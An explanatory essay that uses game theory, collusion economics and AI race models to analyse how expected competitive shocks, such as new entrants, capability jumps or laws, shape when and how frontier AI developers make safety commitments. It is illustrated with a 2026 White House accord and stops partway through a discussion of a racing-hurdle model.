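# Anticipated competitive shocks and the timing of AI safety commitments

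## What are competitive shocks, and what does timing a commitment mean?

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on the safety of their most capable AI systems at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They did not agree to its first deadlines until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). CNA reports that the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

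The case is an example of how AI developers time their safety promises when they expect their situation to change. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A commitment here is a promise to do something, or not to do it, that carries a penalty if broken, whether a fine, a lost contract or just embarrassment. Developers make these promises while watching for a new rival, a sudden technical advance or a coming law, and their expectations affect what they will promise and when.

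### Kinds of competitive shock

A competitive shock is a marked change in how much rivals gain from speed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, trace that gain to first-mover advantages in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The first company can patent its work or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before others do. They add that this advantage may not exist in AI, because a company that enters late can free-ride on the leader's research, learn from the leader's market and act under clearer regulation. If companies gain about as much from coming second as from coming first, few events in the industry will amount to a shock.

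A new entrant raises the gain from speed by narrowing the gap between the leader and the next company. Askell and colleagues cite earlier work on perpetual research races, in which companies compete to stay ahead with no finish line. In these races, the further back the second company is, the less reason the leader has to trade safety for speed. An entrant that starts close behind therefore gives the leader more reason to make that trade, while one that starts far behind may change very little.

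A capability jump can also weaken the restraint that ordinary market feedback places on a company. Askell and colleagues use the example of a company that develops systems for cyber attack and defence more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. It could profit from them without waiting for customers to judge the product. Nobody knows how likely such jumps are. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically. It might accelerate if, for instance, AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

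Capital needs are a less obvious source of competitive shocks. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A company that has raised that much money presumably loses more for each month a product is late, so a rise in the cost of staying at the frontier can increase the pressure to hurry even when no rival has done anything new. Higher costs can also drive out weaker rivals, which would reduce the pressure.

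Law can also raise or lower the gain from speed. A statute that fines unsafe releases lowers the gain once it is in force, but if the statute exempts systems already on the market, it raises the gain in the months before it takes effect.

Whether the parties expected the shock matters as much as its source. A shock is anticipated if the parties expect it before it happens. Such a shock can shape the terms of a promise, even if it never arrives, because companies act on what they expect. If it does arrive, it can also test whether they keep the promise. An unforeseen shock can test a promise too, but it cannot have shaped the terms.

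Companies know the date of some anticipated shocks but not others. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that an executive order issued on the day of the accord gave the US government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. A definition is a small step, but later legal duties could depend on it, and companies knew when the proposal was due. They had no such date for legislation. The accord's measures might one day become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but on the day of the accord President Trump also promised never to "stifle" the technology. Given both, companies could reasonably have disagreed widely about how likely a law was.

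The usual measure for a shock without a date is the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the shock happens, given that it has not happened yet. If two developers put the hazard of a serious new rival at 5 per cent a month (an invented figure), they should put the chance of one appearing within a year at about 46 per cent. They cannot identify the last month before the rival appears and plan around it, as they could with a statute that has a fixed starting date.

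### Four moments, and who is bound

Saying that a company committed "early" may refer to any of four moments. Announcing a commitment makes the company's intent public and changes what rivals expect, but a company that backs out afterwards loses little except reputation. Signing settles who the parties are and usually the wording. A commitment takes effect when it first requires conduct that the company might otherwise have skipped. The parties revise a commitment when they change its terms, either under a procedure they wrote in advance or because the old terms no longer suit them.

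These moments can be years apart. Suppose a developer whose best model is far below a certain capability level promises to withhold any model above it. The company gives up nothing until it builds a model that exceeds that level. If a strong rival has appeared by then, the promise starts costing the company money just when it is hardest to keep. The White House accord also spreads its requirements over time, though less widely. If a shock came in mid-January 2027, signatories that were on schedule would have auditors, but their minimum control standards would not yet be due.

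Early lock-in means fixing the content of a commitment before the expected shock, so that it is hard to change later. It depends as much on how the commitment can be revised as on when it is signed. A commitment signed years ahead is not locked in if the company can rewrite it at a week's notice.

A commitment is "voluntary" if a party entered it by choice, and "binding" if law, contract or sanction can enforce it. It can be both, as when a developer freely signs a contract with a penalty clause. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so it is voluntary and not binding in the sense used here. The same is true of most of what AI companies have promised. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. They add that only a few jurisdictions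 have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

A safety framework is also a single-company commitment, which the developer can adopt or drop without anyone else's consent. In a multi-party commitment, each company gets restraint from the others in return for its own, but only from those that sign. Hindustan Times reported, for example, that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Companies can also sign a joint commitment without adopting common rules. Business Standard points out that the accord has no single testing method and no common government-appointed auditor.

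Developers disagree about how much of the problem is shared. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for letting safety measures catch up. The heads of Nvidia and Meta played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

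### Two developers and one table

A company may sincerely want a safer industry and still cut its own safety work. The standard explanation is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out the game on two colleagues in 1950.

Two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. Racing means developing as fast as possible. Restraint means keeping investment in safety at some acceptable level, which is how Askell and colleagues define cooperation between AI companies. They stress that companies cooperating in this sense still compete over research and products. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

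| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are invented, and for a single round only their order matters. If B chooses restraint, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is therefore better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by choosing restraint. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

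Askell and colleagues describe how this could happen. One company spends less on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their own safety spending to recover. In the extreme, companies continue until winning is barely worth the effort. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also want to reach the market first, do not behave like this because regulation and liability already make them pay for much of the harm that unsafe products cause. In the table, if a regulator reliably deducted 3 from the payoff of any developer that raced, the payoff would be 2 for racing alone and −2 for mutual racing, and restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

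The same paper names five factors that help companies cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the table: a large shared gain from mutual restraint (the 3), a small loss for a company that shows restraint when its rival does not (the 0), a small gain from exploiting a restrained rival (the 5) and a heavy shared loss when everyone races (the 1). A competitive shock changes one or more of these numbers. For instance, a capability jump might raise the 5 to 9.

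In a single round, that change would make no difference, because both developers race already. It matters because the developers compete over successive models, and each can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose that B restrains until A races, and then races in every later period. If A races, it gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). Whether A races depends on its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. At 0.9, the losses of the next two periods count as 1.8 and 1.62, which together exceed the gain, so A restrains. At 0.2, all the future losses together count as only 0.5, so A races.

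A company's discount factor may be low because it expects the rivalry to end, even if its managers are not short-sighted. John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's experiment, observed that a fixed chance that the game ends after each round has the same effect as discounting. A discount factor of 0.9 can therefore mean that a company cares slightly less about the next period than about this one, or that it sees a 10 per cent chance in each period that the rivalry will end. Askell and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. If progress is very rapid, responsible development may come to resemble a game with a single round, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Expecting a shock can therefore change what a company will promise today.

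A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep without an outside enforcer. If both developers follow the rule "restrain until the other races, then race for ever", their agreement is self-enforcing at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.2. Game theorists usually require subgame perfection, a stricter condition under which each party would still want to follow its rule at every point the game could reach, including after a breach. The threat to race for ever meets this condition because, once A is going to race in every period, B can do no better than race as well.

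Permanent racing is self-enforcing too, and the payoffs alone do not determine which of the two patterns the companies will settle into. Publicly signing a commitment can therefore help even if no court would enforce it, because it can lead each company to expect restraint from the other. But the argument assumes that each player sees what the other did in every earlier round. AI developers do not see each other's safety work this way, and Askell and colleagues think that safety may be extremely hard to measure even for people who understand a system's technical details. An auditor that both sides trust would help, but only to the extent that the auditor can measure safety.

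A known final round can also undermine cooperation. If both developers know that the rivalry will last exactly ten rounds, neither can punish a breach in the tenth, so both race in it. Restraint in the ninth round then earns nothing in the tenth, so both race in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, real people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds. The theory therefore probably overstates how fast a known end date destroys cooperation, though companies with boards and investors may not behave like individual players in an experiment.

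### The dispute over committing early

One argument for developers committing before the stakes rise is that, as in the table, it is easier to give up the chance of a 5 than the chance of a 9. Another is that customers and courts respond to harm that has already occurred. Askell and colleagues argue that if progress comes in leaps, measures taken beforehand, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may work better than either. Some failures might also be irreversible, so learning from them would come too late.

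The opposing view is that people who write rules before they understand the technology may get them wrong, and the rules may then be hard to remove. Askell and colleagues accept much of this. They write that regulators who cannot assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation or even increase the danger to the public. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act too early and leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues do not say which risk is greater.

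Opponents of early rules also suspect that they protect incumbents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the largest AI companies discussed the regulation of frontier models with the government at the White House in August, and that smaller labs were unhappy. Their complaint suggests that they expect to lose, but it does not establish that the rules favour the large companies. Still, the worry has a basis in economics. An agreement among competitors to hold back can spare the public a harm, as when polluters agree to pollute less, or cost the public money, as when sellers agree to stop a price war. A pact among leading developers to go slowly could do both, and the companies that sign it are poorly placed to judge how much it does of each.

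## Why does an expected shock change what rivals will promise today?

A developer that breaks an agreement gains immediately but suffers the consequences later, so its expectations about the future affect whether it will keep a promise now. Its rival can work this out too, and will consider it before signing anything.

### The condition for restraint

In the payoff table above, a breach gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Restraint is at least as good as a breach when that sum is at least 2, or when δ is at least 0.5. With other payoffs, the threshold is the one-off gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per period.

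Now suppose that each period brings a chance q of a shock that ends the agreement's value. After the shock, the two developers earn the same whether or not they restrained before, perhaps because a newcomer has overtaken them both. Like a chance that the rivalry itself ends, this acts as extra discounting, so next period's loss has a weight of δ(1 − q) instead of δ. The condition for restraint becomes:

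δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5

Restraint holds for q up to about 0.44 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only up to about 0.17 at a discount factor of 0.6. Because the payoffs are invented, only the direction of the effect applies to real companies. Each side has less reason to keep its word when such a shock is more likely.

Economists know this result from the study of collusion, in which firms keep prices high without a court to enforce the arrangement. Economists usually study collusion to help governments break it up, but the incentives are the same as in the table. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, starts from two firms that sell the same product at the same cost. Either can capture the whole market by undercutting the other. If an outside innovator may wipe out both firms, they behave as if their discount factor were multiplied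 by their chance of surviving each period.

The threshold is the same if the innovator is one of the two firms, because in that model a firm is as likely to make the breakthrough after cheating as before. That assumption is hard to believe for AI, since a developer that races presumably improves its own chance of a capability jump. The formula therefore probably understates the temptation to cheat.

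A temporary shock undermines restraint much less than a lasting one. Ivaldi and colleagues also consider a rival that may enter for one period, disrupt the market and leave. Applied to the table, their formula allows restraint at a discount factor of 0.9 even if the chance of such an interruption is as high as 0.89 in every period. Developers deciding what to promise therefore need to estimate both how likely a shock is and how long it will last.

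An entrant may also stay and want a share of the agreement. In the same pricing model, a third firm raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement from 0.5 to 0.67, because each firm gets a smaller share of the joint profit and can take more from the others by cheating. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.6 could therefore keep their agreement, but three could not. According to *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (2014), collusion is easier to sustain before entry than after it if firms use the most effective punishments available, but not if they respond to a breach by competing for ever.

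Restraint is also easier to sustain when rivals can respond quickly. A period in these formulas is the time a developer needs to notice a breach and react to it. Suppose the hazard is 5 per cent a month, the invented figure from the previous section, and the discount factor is 0.9 a year. If developers can react only once a year, q is about 0.46 and δ(1 − q) is about 0.49, just too low to sustain restraint. If they can react every month, q is 0.05, the monthly discount factor is about 0.99, and δ(1 − q) is about 0.94. Restraint then holds easily, even though the likelihood of the shock and the companies' patience haven't changed. Ivaldi and colleagues give a real case of a buyer using this effect to make suppliers compete. The US government bought vaccines in bulk so that its suppliers would compete for bigger contracts less often, which gave them more to gain from undercutting each other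 and longer to wait for any retaliation.

### A shock with a known date

Suppose instead that everyone knows the shock will arrive right after the tenth period. Both developers will race in period ten, so neither has a reason to hold back in any earlier one. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it applies just as it would in a rivalry of exactly ten rounds.

A shock that has a 10 per cent chance of arriving after each period also comes after ten periods on average, but restraint holds in this case, with δ(1 − q) at 0.81 for a discount factor of 0.9. The dated shock undermines restraint because the developers can identify a last period. In theory they don't need to know the exact date. If a statute is certain to start at some point in the next two years, they can reason backwards from the latest possible date.

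The argument works only if the shock makes the agreement lose its value at that date, which not every dated shock does. The capability jump from the previous section raises the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 9. After the jump, a developer that breaches the agreement gains 6 and still loses 2 in every later period, so the minimum discount factor that sustains restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Two developers with a discount factor of 0.9 can keep restraining through the jump, even if they know its date. With a discount factor of 0.7, they can't sustain restraint after the jump. If both therefore expect to race then, the period before the jump becomes a final round and restraint unravels back to the present, even though today's payoffs alone would have supported an agreement.

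Cooperation does not unravel so completely among people in experiments. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), which uses the same payoffs as the table, cites experiments in which players cooperated more at the start of longer games and less as a game went on. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation typically settles at 10 to 20 per cent even in a round that everyone knows is the last.

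One explanation, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* summarises, is that players are unsure whether the other side is purely calculating. If the other side might cooperate for reasons of its own, a calculating player can gain by cooperating too for most of a long game. For AI developers, this would mean that a rival's reputation for sincerity about safety can sustain an agreement for a while, even among companies that are not sincere.

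*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gets cooperation by restricting players' choices. Each player picks a single probability of following the rule "cooperate until someone defects" and applies it at every point in the game, so nobody can plan to cheat only at the end. With the table's payoffs, full cooperation is then stable in any game of three rounds or more. This restriction seems to describe a company waiting for a statute poorly, since companies plan around dates all the time. It might fit a developer whose safety testing is so deeply built into its routines that the developer could not drop the testing for a single release.

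### High stakes now, lower stakes later

Some shocks leave an agreement in place but change how much is at stake in a given period. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied this case for colluding firms that face changing demand. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), sets out the assumptions. The firms are identical and compete indefinitely. They all observe demand before setting prices, and after a breach they return permanently to full competition. High demand in one period doesn't help them predict demand in the next.

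When demand is high, a firm gains more by undercutting the others, but the punishment it expects is no worse than usual. Above a certain level of demand, the firms can no longer hold the monopoly price, so they lower it just enough that nobody wants to cheat, and the agreement never breaks down. If they could choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price, they would compete fully whenever demand was high.

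Developers that expect an occasional period of very high stakes might similarly agree in advance to weaker terms for those periods, such as a shorter testing time before release, to keep their agreement alive. An expected shock can therefore weaken a commitment without anyone breaking it. If the agreement allows only full restraint or none, the developers may end up with none when the stakes are highest.

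In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) instead assume that demand rises and falls in a cycle that firms can foresee. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude during recessions, because a price war would then cost them little profit. For the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

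The two results seem to conflict because "boom" means something different in each model, as Fabra (2003) points out in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms in a boom expect demand to fall in the next period. In both models, then, agreements are most fragile when firms can gain a lot by breaking them now and would lose less later.

In a simple case from Ivaldi and colleagues, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if demand is equally likely to be 50 per cent above or below average. It rises to about 0.63 if high and low demand alternate, so that firms know which comes next. Foreseeing the swing raises the threshold slightly more because firms at the top of the cycle know that any punishment would begin when demand is low.

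Fabra also shows that if capacity is tight enough, collusion is harder in booms than in downturns, because firms in a boom cannot punish a cheat by flooding the market. In Haltiwanger and Harrington's model they always can, since they can produce more at the same cost. For AI developers, the equivalent of capacity is computing power. A developer whose data centres are already full cannot easily speed up in response to a rival's breach, but the same shortage limits what the rival can gain from it. If developers expect a chip shortage, theory alone does not determine which effect will be larger.

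The evidence for these models is mixed, and all of it concerns prices. Rotemberg and Saloner found support in American railroads in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s and the price of cement. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in US manufacturing more widely, in either booms or recessions, but it did find that industries with high margins behaved more as Rotemberg and Saloner would predict. Applying the models to safety commitments means relying on reasoning that has not been tested on anything similar.

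### A leader and a fast follower

So far the two developers have been equals and a shock has hit both in the same way, but often one expects to come out of it stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examined how an expected shift in power affects agreements between states. Suppose one state expects to have a better chance of winning a war next year. Because war is costly, both states would prefer some peaceful division of what they are disputing. But the rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and no authority can hold it to the earlier terms. The other state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

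Fearon stresses that this can happen between states that understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. If the same is true of companies, even honest reassurances about good intentions will not solve the problem.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the mechanism applies beyond war, to some coups and to politicians' attempts to put a policy out of their successors' reach. In each case, the parties cannot commit to how they will divide the benefits in future, each can take a wasteful step to lock in a share now, and the share each can lock in changes over time. Agreement fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the parties would jointly save by agreeing.

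For AI developers, the wasteful step is an all-out race for the first-mover advantages that Askell and colleagues list, such as scarce hardware and customers who find it hard to switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a race would destroy a fifth of the market's value and that the leader would have a 70 per cent chance of winning the rest. If they race now, the leader can expect 56 per cent of the original value (0.7 × 0.8) and the follower 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8). A pact that gave the leader 65 per cent and the follower 35 per cent would be better for both.

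But the follower is catching up, and by next year it will have a 60 per cent chance of winning. It could then get 48 per cent of the value by racing and would not settle for less, whatever it had promised. That leaves at most 52 per cent for the leader, which is less than the 56 per cent it can expect by racing today. If one year's income matters little to either company, the leader races now. If the follower's chance were going to reach only 50 per cent, the follower could get 40 per cent by racing, and a pact could still give the leader up to 60. With a fifth of the value at risk, agreement fails once the expected shift exceeds 25 percentage points.

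The expected shock can also favor the leader. If the leader expects a capability jump that will put it too far ahead to catch, it cannot credibly promise to share the benefits or slow down afterwards, so the follower has reason to race before the jump happens.

Restraint can cause the shift in power. A leader that slows down lets the follower catch up, much as a state that gives up strategic land makes its rival stronger in the next dispute. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The two countries went to war that winter. Powell reports a more hopeful result from Fearon's later work, in which states never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Agreement breaks down when a single concession changes it abruptly. A leader might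 therefore accept a series of short delays but refuse one long pause, even if the total delay is the same.

The argument should be adjusted before it is applied to companies. States have no court above them, whereas a follower could sign an enforceable contract or submit to a regulator, as far as competition law allows. Losing ground in a market is also less final than losing a war. The evidence is modest even for war. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growing power was enough by itself to cause the First World War, though it made German leaders more willing to risk war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies his theory to states racing to build superintelligence, where the lack of an enforcer is a more realistic assumption than it is between two companies in one country.

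Fearon also describes a situation in which patience does not help. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Since the victim cannot retaliate, neither is restrained by the prospect of future dealings. The payoff table rules this out by assuming that a developer that restrains alone loses one period and can then respond. If developers expect a jump so large that whoever makes it first can shut the others out for good, the table no longer describes their position, and a discount factor of 0.9 is no reason to expect restraint.

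Fearon's remedy for shifting power is for the rising side to give away or limit some of its new strength in advance. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. A follower might similarly accept a limit on its computing power, as long as the leader could verify it.

### When an expected shock strengthens restraint

If future cooperation will be worth more, breaking an agreement today puts more at risk. Ivaldi and colleagues show that steady market growth at a rate g effectively multiplies the discount factor by 1 + g. Firms with a discount factor of 0.48 could not collude in a flat market but could just manage it in one that grows by 5 per cent each period. The result assumes that no new firms enter. Growth tends to attract entrants, which is one reason competition authorities have often treated it as an obstacle to collusion,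 and many companies want to enter the AI market.

A shock can also make mutual restraint more valuable. Suppose both developers expect customers to start paying more for systems from a safe industry, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4 from the next period onwards. A developer that breaches today still gains 2 but now loses 3 in every later period, so the threshold discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Developers with a discount factor of 0.45 would restrain themselves today only because they expect this change. If it were three periods away instead of one or two, it would count for too little now, and both would race in the meantime.

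Expecting a good law does not necessarily make developers hold back before it takes effect. In the previous section, a regulator that deducted 3 from the payoff of any developer that raced made restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. If both developers expect such a law on a known date and intend to comply with it, they will get 3 each from then on, however they behaved before. A breach in the last period before the law therefore does not reduce their later payoffs, and voluntary restraint unravels backward from that date just as it would before a harmful shock. A law that reserved government contracts for companies with a good safety record would give developers a reason to hold back before it took effect, because racing could lose them those contracts.

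## When do developers in a race choose to slow down?

The payoff table in the previous sections takes the gain from racing as given. Models of AI races are attempts to derive that gain from how fast each developer moves, how dangerous that speed is and who bears the harm when something goes wrong. Three families of model give different answers about when a developer would choose to slow down, largely because they rest on different assumptions about the danger.

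None of these models includes a shock that developers can see coming. Reworking their formulas to add a rival or speed up safety research would compare the settled situations before and after the change, but it wouldn't show how developers behave while they wait for it.

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, every team chooses either safe development, which has a cost and proceeds at speed 1, or unsafe development, which has no cost and proceeds at a higher speed, s. Teams split a small benefit every round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and a team that is unsafe half the time has half that probability. An unsafe team may also be caught and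 lose that round's benefit.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 teams and record which behaviour spreads. The teams tend to copy whichever of them are doing better instead of working out their best strategy.

The longer the race, the less the prize is worth per round. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit per round is 4. Over 100 rounds, the prize comes to 100 a round, so winning is nearly all that matters. Over a million rounds, it comes to 0.01 a round, so teams care about what they earn along the way. In the longer race, safe behaviour spreads if either the risk of a setback or the chance of getting caught is high enough.

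In a short race, the risk of a setback, p, has to be much higher for teams to choose safety. Two teams share the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe teams finish s times as fast, so each earns s times as much per round if it avoids a setback. Both are therefore better off safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize, and other teams copy its success. Once Han and colleagues account for this, safe behaviour is more likely to spread than unsafe behaviour only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

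If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, teams choose safety without any rule. Below 33 per cent, they are unsafe and all earn more that way. Between the two, they end up unsafe although they would all earn more if they were all safe. A rule enforcing safety makes them better off only in this middle range. In a long race, teams can instead choose safety when they would earn more on average by taking risks.

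These conclusions depend on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the teams' average payoff. Even in the version where a setback also harms the other teams, nobody outside the race loses anything. A 30 per cent risk of disaster falls in the range where they advise against enforcing safety, and that advice would be hard to defend if the disaster harmed the public.

A capability jump that brought the finish closer would turn a long race into a short one, and developers that had been safe for years might start cutting corners. This is inferred from comparing long and short races, because the number of rounds in the model is fixed throughout a race. The model does cover races with more teams. In a short race, adding teams eliminates the range in which they choose safety unprompted, because one unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. An expected entrant would therefore strengthen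 the case for a safety rule.

Faster safety research could make teams more or less likely to choose safe development, depending on what it improved. If it made unsafe development less likely to fail, so that p fell from 85 to 60 per cent, teams that had been safe would switch to unsafe development. If it made safe development quicker, so that s fell from 1.5 to 1.2, the upper threshold would fall from 78 to 72 per cent, and teams facing a risk of 75 per cent would choose to be safe.

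### Pledges backed by penalties

A regulator needs to know both p and s to tell which range a race is in, and it rarely does when a technology is new. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a policy for short races that works without this knowledge. Penalising every unsafe team helps when the risk is in the middle range but makes teams worse off when the risk is low.

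Their alternative is a safety pledge that each of two teams can offer to make before the race, at a small cost. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. If a team commits and then behaves unsafely, either the other team or an outside institution slows it down. A team that punishes its partner also loses some speed. A team that declines to commit faces no penalty for unsafe behavior.

In the simulations, voluntary safety commitments, with punishment for teams that broke them, produced more safety in the middle range of risk than punishment alone did, and they left low-risk teams free to go fast. Teams that are willing to commit act safely only when their rival has committed too. A team that declines therefore loses its rival's restraint, while one that commits and then cheats is slowed down as punishment.

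Developers in this model choose whether to make the pledge, but they are punished if they break it. The White House accord carries no penalty, so the result does not support it. Enforcement by an institution is easier to imagine than punishment by peers, since a company has few lawful ways to slow a rival down, while a regulator could delay the offender's next release. Letting developers decline the pledge looks harmless partly because this model, like the earlier one, assumes that outsiders bear none of the loss.

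### A safety threshold that keeps rising

In both these models, the danger depends on how often a team cuts corners, and safety research does not advance during the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead makes the danger depend on how far capability is ahead of safety.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than a racing firm. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It would permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

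Firms that pace move with the threshold at speed g. If both race instead, each firm's capability grows faster by 1 − g, and its profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard from racing is lower than this extra profit growth, racing is worth more to each firm, and they cannot sustain pacing. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its capability falls behind its rival's. It therefore slows down alone only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

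In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Racing is the only stable outcome of the two below 0.5, and pacing is the only one above 1. Between the cutoffs, both are stable. (If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace from a tie, because pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm for every unit of current profit and racing is worth about 0.345. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival races throughout. A public commitment could therefore help most between the cutoffs, even without a penalty.

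The firms also need to start pacing early enough. If capability is already too far above the threshold, even firms that would otherwise pace will race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to disaster in the meantime. This suggests that a sudden capability jump could prevent restraint, and that an agreement made before the jump would be more likely to succeed. However, the model only includes steady changes in capability, so it can't be used to test whether the agreement would survive the jump.

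Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by keeping level with the threshold. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.45 whenever capability is above the threshold. With g at 0.5, the hazard is below both cutoffs and the firms race. With g at 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and only pacing is stable. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable however close g comes to 1.

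The firms know g from the start, so the model doesn't cover a speed-up that they only expect. By the reasoning in the previous section, expecting a speed-up could strengthen restraint today because future cooperation would be worth more. It could also weaken restraint, since a firm that raced ahead would be in danger for less time before safety caught up.

The model includes only two firms. If both expect a new entrant to race whatever they do, their position resembles that of a firm whose rival never slows down. They would then need a hazard above 1, rather than 0.5, to justify slowing down. If they expect the entrant to slow down when they do, the 0.5 cutoff might still apply.

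The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. But AI developers test models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new capability is visible and affects profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the lag, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races too. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any lag. Pacing survives any lag if the hazard is high enough, and in between it survives only if the lag is short.

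The tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard. With the values above, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Developers that consider disaster fairly unlikely would therefore need to observe each other's internal work almost in real time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag.

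### What a month's delay has to be worth

Another measure of willingness to slow down is how much safety a developer would want in return for a month's delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this measure to a model of N competing labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses, once, what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain. Otherwise, one lab wins a prize for commercial leadership, and each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a given rival by roughly a fraction κ.

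Suppose one lab considers arriving a month later than the others. It loses r, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its payoff later. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In return, the catastrophe becomes less likely. If V is the amount by which the total hazard over the race would fall if every lab took an extra month, one lab's delay achieves only V/N. The lab therefore accepts the delay if

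V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. If all labs had to follow a common rule, the hurdle would be only r. They would all arrive together, so no lab's chance at the prize would change, and they would get the full reduction in hazard.

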